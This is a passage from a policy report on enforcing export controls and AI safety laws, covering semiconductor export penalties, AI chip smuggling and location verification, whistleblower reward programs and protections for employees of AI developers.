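BIS charged Applied Materials over 54 shipments and two attempted ones, made between November 2020 and July 2022 and worth $126.25 million in total. In February 2026 the company admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million, the statutory maximum of twice that value. If the statute had capped fines only at its fixed sum per violation, the maximum for the 56 violations would have been about $21 million. California's cap of $1 million per violation would have allowed $56 million.

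The company must also carry out two internal audits of its exports of chipmaking equipment to China, covering 2026 and 2027. The second report is due in July 2028, six years after the last violation. BIS imposed a three-year export ban but suspended it as long as the company pays and completes the audits on time. BIS (2026) announced that the compliance employees and senior executives responsible no longer worked at the company. The Justice Department and the SEC closed their investigations without action, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026).

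Most of the delay in this case came after the authorities had begun investigating the company. Federal prosecutors subpoenaed it in August 2022, according to a Tom's Hardware report on the company's securities filings. That was only a month after the last charged attempt, but the settlement took another three and a half years. By then, almost five years had passed since the first completed shipment, close to the usual five-year limitation period for federal civil penalties. David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, has supported a longer period for export cases, according to Mondaq.

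### When does a fine of twice the sale deter?

Suppose a company makes an illegal sale worth V at a profit margin of m, and the authorities catch it with probability p. The company gains m × V from the sale. The fine is 2 × V, so the company expects to lose p × 2V. If the company considers only money, the fine deters it when p is greater than m/2. At a 40% margin, the authorities have to catch more than 20% of illegal sales.

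If Applied Materials earned a 40% margin on the shipments, its profit was about $50 million, the same as the developer's gain in the running example. The fine was five times that amount, which is enough to cancel the expected profit if one violation in five leads to a fine and the company pays immediately.

In fact it paid about four years after a typical shipment. At a discount rate of 10%, lower than the 15% assumed for a fast-growing AI developer, a dollar due in four years is worth 68 cents today, so the necessary detection probability rises from 20% to about 29%.

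| Fine | 20% margin | 40% margin | 80% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the sale (upper starting figure in an ordinary case) | 29% | 59% | Cannot deter |
| Twice the sale (current maximum) | 15% | 29% | 59% |
| Four times the sale (proposed maximum) | 7% | 15% | 29% |

*Detection probability needed to deter an illegal sale, if payment comes four years later and the discount rate is 10%.*

The last row reflects a November 2025 bill that would raise the maximum penalty to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction, according to *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025), published by his office. Peters (2026) called the current financial penalties too low to punish and deter violators in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*.

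The table assumes that a company gains only the profit on the sale. Applied Materials was also protecting its relationship with SMIC. If that business brought in $1 billion a year at a 40% margin, and the shipments lowered the chance of losing a year of it by ten percentage points, they added $40 million in expected profit. Deterrence would then require a detection probability of 36% if the fine were paid immediately, and about 52% if it were paid after four years. A fine based on the sale does not account for this kind of gain. An AI developer that skips a test usually has no illegal sale to measure, which is a good argument for a cap based on turnover, like the EU's.

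The calculation also leaves out all consequences other than the civil fine, including criminal fines, confiscated proceeds, legal costs, prison for individuals and the loss of export privileges.

An export ban could be by far the largest of these. Applied Materials had revenue of $25.8 billion in fiscal year 2022, about 90% of it from abroad. If a one-year ban cost it half of those foreign sales at a 40% margin, it would lose about $4.6 billion. Even a 2% chance of that loss is an expected loss of $93 million, compared with $50 million for a fine of $252.5 million at a detection probability of 20%.

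But a supplier that chip factories around the world depend on may doubt that BIS would ever ban it. A front company can close and reopen under another name, so a ban or a fine it can't pay does little to deter it. The main threat is prison for the people behind it.

Criminal charges made a difference in the case of Cadence Design Systems, which sells software and hardware for designing chips. Between 2015 and 2020, Cadence supplied more than $45 million of products to China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015 over its links to nuclear weapons work. The university made some of its purchases through an alias. BIS found that Cadence had "reason to know" who the customer was, and that it kept supplying a related company after its own lawyers noticed the warning signs, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review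 and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in combined civil and criminal penalties, about three times the value of the sales. According to WilmerHale's *Latest DOJ Export Control Enforcement Action Highlights China Risks*, it must also report to the Justice Department for three years. Software often has very high margins, so a fine of twice the sale deters a company like Cadence much less than it deters a manufacturer. The delay was also longer, about ten years for the earliest sales. At a 10% discount rate, a dollar of penalty paid ten years after a sale is worth 39 cents at the time of the sale.

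### How much chip smuggling goes undetected?

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Smugglers typically buy the chips through a company in a third country, then send them to China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated from public evidence, such as press reports, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000.

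That wide range reflects how little is known. In July 2025, the Financial Times instead examined sales contracts and company filings, interviewed people with knowledge of the deals, and found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. This figure is a minimum because it covers only the deals that reporters could trace.

The prosecutions are large compared with the estimated amount of smuggling. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. If a server with eight advanced chips costs about $300,000, that sum would buy about 67,000 chips, nearly half the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. The alleged scheme may have lasted longer than a year, and no court has yet tested the charges. Still,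 either the authorities have found a substantial share of the smuggling by value, or there was much more of it than the median estimate. I think the second is more likely, because one network probably didn't handle half the trade.

Checks on the goods uncover some smuggling. In fiscal year 2025, BIS detained 705 shipments, seized 232 and completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Most of the end-use checks were visits after delivery to see whether the goods were where they should be. These figures cover all controlled exports, including aircraft parts and firearms, so only some of them concern chips.

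Journalists have publicized enforcement cases more often than they have prompted them. In November 2023, Reuters reported that Applied Materials was under criminal investigation (BNN Bloomberg, 2023), but the company had disclosed the first subpoena a year earlier.

Outsiders did make the discovery in the case of Huawei, the Chinese technology company that the United States has cut off from advanced chip factories. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, alerted the US government and cut off Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose order matched the chip. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and BIS added it to the Entity List in January 2025.

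TSMC's checks on its customer failed to reveal where the chips were going, but an outside laboratory could still find the evidence in the finished product. A released AI model contains no comparable evidence that a safety test was skipped.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips, began with official monitoring. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described most of its course in a joint statement:

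- In 2024 the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring possible chip diversion, and opened an investigation.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company's site and interviewed its chief executive, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.
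- In October 2025 press reports made the investigation public.
- On November 12, 2026, CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that Megaspeed had hired an American law firm to lead a full count of its chips.
- On November 16, 2026, the two departments issued their joint statement, which announced no charges against the company.

A week later, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. Singapore was still trying to find out who had ended up using the chips, according to *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026). Its prime minister said that Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls and that the United States had not provided all the information Singapore asked for. Two years after officials first became suspicious, they had still not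 publicly established whether Megaspeed broke the law.

### Has tougher enforcement reduced diversion?

The rise in penalties looks smaller over a longer period. Seagate, which makes hard drives, paid $300 million in 2023 for supplying Huawei, as Supply Chain Dive notes. That fine nearly equals the total for 2025, so the eighteenfold increase officials describe exaggerates the trend by comparing 2025 only with 2024. Cadence alone accounted for more than 40% of the 2025 total.

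Indictments are a steadier measure because one large company can't dominate the count. They rose 45%, from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025. For chip smuggling, the joint statement on Megaspeed counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration.

The budget of BIS's enforcement unit is also growing, from $87 million in fiscal year 2025 to $122 million in 2026. In his testimony *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), who runs the agency, asked Congress for $301 million for 2027. That would raise the number of positions from 299 to 669 and the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. Kessler said his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. In that situation, a tip or a suspicious shipping record may add little to the probability of detection, because nobody has time to pursue it.

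Peters argued that enforcement brings in more money than it costs, since the unit's cases yielded about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in fiscal year 2025. The amount collected is a poor measure of deterrence, because the unit would collect nothing if every exporter obeyed the law.

Meanwhile, BIS seems to be doing less to explain its rules. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* finds that government training and outreach have slowed, and *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes an agency that engages less with industry. BIS answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, about 15% more than the year before, but companies may have asked more questions because they had fewer other ways to get guidance. Larger fines give companies a reason to hire better compliance staff, but the fines don't clarify terms that the rules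 leave undefined.

The officials' statements about diversion conflict. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that companies used to treat export controls as a cost of doing business and that this had changed dramatically. Five months earlier, Peters had told Congress that violators were exploiting the unit's small size by increasing their diversion. Both men were asking for more resources, and neither offered a measurement. *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that BIS announced further controls in November 2026 to stop AI chips from reaching China through third countries, so the agency evidently didn't think the problem was solved.

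BIS could get better evidence by choosing some end-use checks at random every year. The share in which officers couldn't find the goods would show whether diversion was rising or falling. The price of smuggled chips would also help. If smugglers feared prosecution more, they would want more money for the risk, and the gap between prices in China and elsewhere should widen. But that gap also depends on demand in China and on how many chips the United States allows companies to sell there. The United States relaxed its policy on some advanced chips in January 2026.

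### Could chips prove where they are?

An end-use check requires a visit from an officer and usually the cooperation of a foreign government. Location verification would do part of this work remotely. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server would send the chip a random message, and the chip would use its key to sign a reply that no other device could produce.

The time a chip takes to reply to a server's message limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Hainan Island, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A slow reply alone proves nothing, since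 the network may be congested, but a chip that repeatedly answers late or not at all gives investigators a reason to visit.

Location checks could greatly strengthen deterrence. If an illegal sale has a 40% margin, a 10% chance of detection and a four-year delay before any fine, the smuggler gains 40 cents per dollar of sales and expects to lose fines worth about 14 cents today. Doubling the maximum fine, from twice the sale to four times, would raise the expected loss to 27 cents, which is still less than the gain. If location checks raised the chance of detection to 50% and cut the delay to two years, the expected loss under the existing maximum would be 83 cents.

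These detection figures are only illustrative, because no country has yet used such checks on a large scale. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location verification for export-controlled chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays, but that customers would choose whether to install it. Smugglers presumably wouldn't install it, so voluntary checks would mostly confirm the location of chips that had not been smuggled.

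Even compulsory location checks would have gaps. Smugglers might extract a chip's key and put it in a device that answers from the permitted country, or keep the chip offline and accept that it will eventually attract attention. Chips already in China may lack the necessary features. A chip that is in Malaysia can still serve a customer in Beijing over the internet, so investigators would also need the cloud company's records of who used it.

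## Do rewards for whistleblowers raise the chance of detection?

Rewards probably bring more violations to light. The best evidence comes from fraud against the US government, where a whistleblower's share of the money recovered can reach millions of dollars. California, New York and Illinois pay nothing to people who report breaches of their AI safety laws. Even if California did, a share of its $1 million maximum penalty would be small compared with what an AI researcher can lose by speaking out.

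A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing, usually by their own employer. When a developer skips a safety test, its staff may be the only people who know, so persuading one of them to report it could raise the chance of detection more than hiring another investigator would.

### How the two American designs work

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower program in 2010. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency pays people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a case with sanctions above $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The whistleblower only supplies information, and the SEC decides whether to investigate and what to charge.

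Merrill Lynch, a brokerage owned by Bank of America, used accounting tricks to withdraw billions of dollars of customer funds for its own trading. Insiders told the SEC, and Merrill paid $415 million in 2016. Two years later the agency awarded three of them $83 million, a fifth of the settlement (Grunewald 2025, *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*). The SEC made the largest award so far, $279 million, in May 2023.

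The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, when it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275 others. In fiscal year 2026 it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to Smoak (2026) in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. That is still far below the $600 million it awarded in 2023 (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*). The National Law Review reported that the program had paid over $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers by the end of fiscal year 2024, so the total now exceeds $2.4 billion. It also reported that cases that relied on whistleblowers had produced more than $6.3 billion in sanctions by the end of fiscal year 2022.

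Enforcement limits the size of awards. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal year 2026. Even if whistleblowers had prompted every order, their awards could total at most about $330 million. A whistleblower who reports foreign bribery earns nothing unless the SEC brings a case, and it brought no foreign bribery cases in 2025.

The False Claims Act of 1863 gives the whistleblower more control. It covers fraud against the government, such as a hospital billing for treatment it never gave. A private person can sue the company on the government's behalf, which lawyers call a *qui tam* suit. The suit stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. The whistleblower normally gets 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the department takes over, and 25% to 30% if they carry on alone. According to Grunewald, about 90% of the $2.2 billion the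 government recovered under the Act in 2022 came from *qui tam* suits.

Private suits could partly protect a law from an enforcement pause like the FCPA's, because a whistleblower can continue when officials lose interest. But all three state AI laws leave penalty suits to the attorney general. A federal judge in Florida also ruled in 2024 that *qui tam* suits, which whistleblowers bring on the government's behalf, are unconstitutional. The US government defended them on appeal.

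Some AI violations might already qualify for a reward under one of these laws. If a developer lied to investors about its safety testing, an employee could report it to the SEC. If it falsely certified its testing to win a government contract, the employee might be able to sue under the False Claims Act. Reporting a skipped test that nobody lied about probably wouldn't qualify under either law.

### Do rewards bring more fraud to light?

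Before they estimated how much accounting fraud stays hidden, Dyck, Morse and Zingales identified who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 (*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, 2010). Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Many others, including journalists, industry regulators and short sellers, exposed the rest.

Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The US government pays many medical bills, so an employee who discovers health care fraud can often sue under the False Claims Act for a share of the money recovered.

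Those are shares of the frauds that came to light, so they don't directly show how much rewards raise the detection rate. If people other than employees expose fraud at the same rate in health care as elsewhere, then for every 100 frauds they expose, employees expose about another 69 in health care and 16 elsewhere. The total would be 169 against 116, or 46% higher with rewards.

If rewards had a similar effect on AI developers, they would raise a detection rate of 10% a year to about 15%. With a five-year limitation period, the penalty needed to deter skipping the assessment in the running example would fall from $175 million to about $129 million, which is still far above California's cap.

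Other differences between the industries weaken the comparison with health care. For example, a nurse or billing clerk can copy an invoice for treatment that never happened, but the evidence of an accounting fraud may be scattered across a company.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) better isolates the effect of money by using federal appeals court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers could expect from False Claims Act suits. Each ruling applied only in some states, so the study compares states where the incentive changed with states where it didn't. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The Justice Department also investigated the suits for longer and joined a larger share of them, and more of them ended in a settlement. This suggests that the extra money didn't mainly attract people with weak claims, which should have lowered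 the share of suits that succeeded.

Whistleblowers also seem to help after an investigation has begun. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) matched government records of employee complaints with US enforcement cases against companies that misreported their finances. When a whistleblower was involved, the average company paid roughly $90 million more in penalties, guilty executives received prison sentences more than two years longer, and regulators started enforcement proceedings sooner. Employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would explain some of the difference in penalties, although the researchers tried to control for this.

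Starting proceedings early is important when the limitation period is short. If California's one-year period runs from the violation, a tip that arrives in the second month with the relevant messages attached may allow a case that otherwise could not be brought.

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) compared companies that faced employee complaints with similar companies that didn't. After the complaints, the first group became less likely to misstate their accounts and less aggressive about avoiding tax, and the change lasted at least two years. Most of these employees had no prospect of a reward, so the study is better evidence for whistleblowing in general than for paying whistleblowers. Some companies might also have improved anyway after an unusually bad year.

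There is less evidence that reward programs deter violations. Grunewald writes that the SEC program's effect on lawbreaking is understudied, but cites research suggesting that the program reduced accounting fraud and insider trading and led companies to strengthen their compliance programs.

### The case against paying for information

Critics expect rewards to attract weak or false tips, and the SEC does receive a large number of tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of its 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, and the agency barred five claimants that year for frivolous award claims. Excluding those two people's tips, it received more than 300 for each person it paid. Staff must read every tip, and critics have long said that the office that sorts them is understaffed.

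A bad tip does little damage if officials recognize it. Beri and Baker (2026) point out in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that false reports weaken deterrence when they succeed, because a company that expects to be punished whether or not it complies has less reason to comply. An AI authority would have an easier job than the SEC in that it would receive tips about a handful of developers rather than the whole securities market. But the tips would be harder to judge, because assessing one about a model evaluation takes technical staff that governments struggle to hire.

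Companies worry more that employees will go straight to the government, leaving them no chance to fix a problem quickly. Three-quarters of SEC whistleblowers in fiscal year 2021 had first tried to report internally, according to *Issue Brief*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The SEC encourages this by raising the award percentage for people who used internal channels. Nobody knows how many more would have reported internally without the prospect of a reward, but most whistleblowers evidently don't treat the program as a reason to bypass their employer.

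Another objection is that rewards might weaken moral motives for reporting. An employee who would have reported out of duty may hesitate if colleagues will assume they did it for the money. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's (2023) review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report but that the evidence on whether rewards displace moral motives is conflicting. They also cite interviews with 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, although all had filed False Claims Act suits and could receive a share of any money recovered. The whistleblowers' accounts may be self-serving, but they suggest that a reward and a sense of duty can coexist.

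Rewards that grow with the fine can also give an employee a reason to wait. Suppose a smuggler has sold $50 million of chips illegally and sells another $10 million each month. If the fine is twice the sales and the whistleblower gets 30%, reporting now is worth $30 million and reporting next month is worth $36 million. If there is a 10% chance that somebody else exposes the scheme first and the employee gets nothing, waiting is still worth $32.4 million on average, so the employee gains by waiting. Once sales reach $100 million, another month raises the reward by only 10%, and the same risk makes waiting slightly unprofitable.

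The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in fiscal year 2025. Whistleblowers who delay also risk getting nothing. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to pay a man who had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme but approached the agency only once its investigation was well under way (Law360, *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*). There is little sign that people commonly wait for the money to grow. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least two-thirds of whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, though very few had a reward to wait for.

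### What 30 whistleblowers had in common

To learn what an office for AI whistleblowers should offer, Beri and Baker studied 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers from Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. They spent one and a half to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded 58 facts about it.

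At least 90% of the 30 whistleblowers worked for the organization they reported. At least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons, and a third or more also had a grudge. Money played a part in eight cases (27%), a share that may be low partly because only four whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. Money might have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

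Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers, a range that reflects cases in which the researchers couldn't tell. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unfairly, and about half suffered damage to their careers. At least four received death threats. Similarly, in a 2010 study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 82% of the named employees said that they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

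Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 43% of the 30 whistleblowers before they reported, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said. An office that keeps whistleblowers informed and visibly pursues good tips might therefore attract more of them without paying larger rewards.

The sample can't show whether a reward would have changed anyone's mind, because it contains nobody who discovered wrongdoing and stayed silent, the people a reward is meant to persuade. It also leaves out whistleblowers whom everyone ignored. Beri and Baker acknowledge both problems and add that famous cases probably underrepresent anonymous whistleblowers, who made up only 13% of the sample. The sample is also small. Even if the 30 were chosen at random from all whistleblowers, eight out of 30 would be consistent with a true share of about 12% to 46%.

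Their case for paying AI whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fine, or more, therefore rests mostly on other people's experiments and on economic theory. They cite a model by Givati (2016), in which the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's gain and with how much the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting. Both are large at a leading AI company.

### What protects an employee of an AI developer?

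No AI-specific law offers a reward, but several protect people who report. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add federal protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. In October 2026, the National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit, was still campaigning for Congress to pass it.

| | California SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU AI Office channel |
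|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors | People who learned of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff |
| What they can report | A violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A breach of the EU AI Act |
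| Whom they can tell | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers and internal investigators | Federal authorities, Congress and managers | The AI Office, anonymously if they wish |
| If the employer retaliates | The employee can sue for a court order and legal fees | Complaint to the Labor Department, then a lawsuit; reinstatement and double back pay | Remedies under the national law of an EU member state |
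| Reward | None | None | None |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Not law | Channel open since November 2025; legal protection since August 2026 |

SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel and to give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern. Its narrow definition of a protected employee would exclude an engineer who happened to see that another team never ran a safety test.

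An older California law fills much of that gap. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects any employee who reports a violation of state, federal or local law to the government or within the company. While SB 53 was still a bill, the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* called this section the most important existing protection for staff at frontier developers. The section became more useful once SB 53 passed, because breaking a safety framework now violates state law and the engineer can report that under section 1102.5. If the danger involves no violation of law, SB 53 protects only the safety staff.

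Reporting to the European Commission is riskier for someone in San Francisco than reporting to American officials. Neither California statute was written for reports to the Commission about breaches of EU law. The federal trade secrets law, as LawAI explains, gives immunity to people who disclose secrets in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, to report a suspected violation. It doesn't list EU officials. American employees may therefore be most afraid to contact the Commission, which can impose by far the largest fines.

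Contracts can silence people even when a statute protects them. A confidentiality agreement bars employees from sharing company information, and a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticizing the company, even based on public facts. In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a lifelong agreement of this kind and giving up equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologized and promised to remove the terms from future contracts.

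American courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers, but an employee can't know in advance whether a court will. SB 53 reduces this doubt by prohibiting developers from using contracts to block the disclosures it protects. The law doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, so a former employee who warns the public may still be sued.

### Why a share of the fine would fail in California

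If California copied the SEC program, including its rule that sanctions must exceed $1 million, a report of a single violation could never earn a reward, because SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. An employee would have to expose at least two violations, and the attorney general would have to persuade a court to count them separately.

Dropping the threshold wouldn't help much, because 30% of the cap is only $300,000.

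| Law | Example of a fine | 10% to 30% share |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million (maximum for one violation) | $100,000 to $300,000 |
| New York and Illinois | $3 million (maximum for one later violation) | $300,000 to $900,000 |
| US export controls | $252.5 million (Applied Materials) | $25 million to $76 million |
| EU AI Act | $2 billion (maximum for a developer with $68 billion in revenue) | $200 million to $600 million |

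*What a whistleblower could receive if each law paid a share of the fine on the SEC's terms.*

A researcher at a frontier developer might have $3 million in equity that they would lose if they quit or the company fired them. About half of the whistleblowers in the 30 cases suffered damage to their careers. If reporting likewise carries a 50% chance of losing the equity, the expected loss is $1.5 million, before counting future pay or legal fees.

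The reward would arrive late, if at all. If the report has a 20% chance of leading to a payment after four years, and the researcher discounts future money at 15% a year, a $300,000 reward is worth about $34,000 on the day they decide whether to report. The reward would have to be about $13 million, or 30% of a $44 million fine, to offset the expected loss.

The 20% may be too high. The SEC denied all 24 award claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Awards also come from money collected, so a successful case against a bankrupt company pays the whistleblower nothing. The SEC's report for 2025 describes a whistleblower who saved SEC staff a great deal of time but was paid nothing because the agency had collected no money.

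Few people decide this way. Someone who believes that a model could help kill thousands of people may report it without a reward, and $34,000 would help with their legal fees. But the law also needs to motivate people with weaker convictions, and for many of them the reward would be too small to change the decision.

Raising the cap would solve the problem, and would do more for deterrence than the reward itself.

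### A reward for reporting smuggled chips

Export controls suit an SEC-style program much better, because fines for violating them can reach twice the value of the illegal sale. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would create such a program at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, first introduced the bill in April 2025.

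Whistleblowers would receive 10% to 30% of the fine collected. The earlier version that IAPS described had a $1 million threshold for the fine, but the text that reached the Senate floor in May 2026 has no minimum. Foreign citizens could claim awards, which matters because most chip smuggling takes place abroad. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, though BIS could ask for their identity before paying. They would qualify for an award only if they swore that their information was true.

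BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. It would then have to update the whistleblower at least every 90 days. An employer that retaliated would have to reinstate the employee with double back pay. The employee could sue within six years of the retaliation or three years of learning about it, with a maximum of ten years. California's attorney general may have far less time to enforce SB 53.

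The bill would generally deny awards to people who learned of a violation through certain compliance or internal audit jobs. They could still claim an award if the company was obstructing an investigation, or 120 days after they reported the problem internally. The exclusion is meant to stop compliance staff from selling information that the company pays them to find. Copying it into AI safety law would be a mistake, because the people who check for violations are often the only ones who know about them. If California's limitation period runs from the violation, a 120-day wait would also use up a third of it.

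The awards would come from a new fund that receives the fines in whistleblower cases. Once BIS had paid all outstanding awards, it could spend the remaining money on other enforcement, and any of it left at the end of each year would go to the Treasury. IAPS objected to a similar provision because it gives the agency a financial reason to pursue unjust penalties, and recommended limiting the fund to awards and the cost of running the program.

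The main difficulty will be collecting fines from smugglers. Many are small resellers in Singapore or Malaysia with few assets and no American presence, and a whistleblower promised 30% of a fine gets nothing if it isn't collected. The bill would work best against large server makers and distributors with assets or business to lose in the United States. Some insiders will report even without a reward. In early 2025 Singaporean authorities arrested three people over $390 million of AI servers after an anonymous tip.

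More tips would also add work for an agency that already has more leads than it can handle. IAPS answers that insiders' tips tend to be better than ordinary leads because they come with documents and an explanation of how the scheme works. This is plausible and consistent with Call and colleagues' findings on how quickly regulators start proceedings.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, as Senator Mark Warner's office announced that month in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. It then went to the House of Representatives, where Thomas Kean, a Republican, and Julie Johnson, a Democrat, had introduced their own version in December 2025. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the House hasn't passed the Senate's bill by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

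### Paying whistleblowers without a large fine

California could instead pay a fixed award for information that proves a serious violation, regardless of the size of the fine. The award needed would depend heavily on how quickly and reliably the state paid. In the example, the researcher needed $13 million because they had a one-in-five chance of payment after four years. With an even chance of payment after one year, about $3.5 million would be enough.

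The money for rewards would have to come from somewhere other than the fines. New York already makes large developers pay for the office that supervises them, and a similar charge could support a reward fund. If ten developers equally shared the cost of two $3.5 million awards a year, each would pay $700,000 a year.

A fixed award can make it profitable to stage a violation and report it. The SEC avoids this by paying a share of the fine, so people who stage a violation lose more from the fine than they gain from the award. With a $1 million fine and a fixed award of $3.5 million, they would gain $2.5 million. A large developer would hardly risk a scandal for that amount, but an employee might quietly let a test lapse and then report it. The state would have to refuse awards to anyone who caused the violation or took part in it, and officials would need enough access to the company's records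 to identify them.

Many employees stay quiet for fear of losing their equity, and replacing it would address that fear more directly. If a company fired the researcher for reporting, a fund would pay them the value of the shares they lost and then try to recover the money from the company. Double back pay, the usual remedy in whistleblower laws, may leave most of this loss uncovered, because shares in a fast-growing developer can be worth far more than the salary. If the shares don't trade publicly, the law would need a method for valuing them, perhaps using the price investors paid in the last funding round before the report.

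This kind of payment doesn't grow with the fine, so it gives employees no reason to delay reporting. It also doesn't depend on the authorities winning a case. An employee who reported a real danger in good faith would get their equity back even if the attorney general ran out of time to sue, or if the developer's framework was so vague that the company had broken no promise. The fund would have to check that the employee had reasonable grounds for the report and that the company fired them because of it. The reason for the firing is often hard to prove, particularly if the company waits a few months and describes it as part of a reorganization.

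## When will a company report its own violation?

A company that has broken a rule saves money by reporting itself only if the reduced penalty is lower than what it expects to lose by staying silent. If reporting halves the fine, it saves money only when the company thinks its chance of getting caught is above 50%. If the company puts that chance at 10%, the reduced fine has to be less than a tenth of the full one. Few leniency policies reduce the fine that much, so they appeal mainly to companies that already expect to be caught or never meant to break the rule.

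Authorities value self-reports because a company can hand over the logs, the messages and the names of everyone involved, while a whistleblower may know about only one skipped test.

### How cheap does reporting have to be?

Let S be the full penalty, p the chance of getting caught, f the share of the penalty that a company pays if it reports, and C the other costs of a case. The company reports if

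f × S + C < p × (S + C)

*The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) says C can include legal fees for an investigation of unknown length, disruption to the business, bad publicity and private lawsuits. In the running example, S is $500 million and p is 10%. If C is $10 million, silence costs $51 million on average, so reporting costs less only if the reduced penalty is below $41 million, or about 8% of the full penalty.

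Delayed detection makes silence more attractive, because a company that reports its violation is penalized sooner than one that gets caught. The table leaves out C and uses the earlier discount rate of 15%.

| Detection rate per year | One-year limit | Five-year limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 7% | 12% |
| 10% | 9% | 29% | 40% |
| 30% | 24% | 60% | 67% |

*Largest share of the full penalty that a company would pay to report, by limitation period.*

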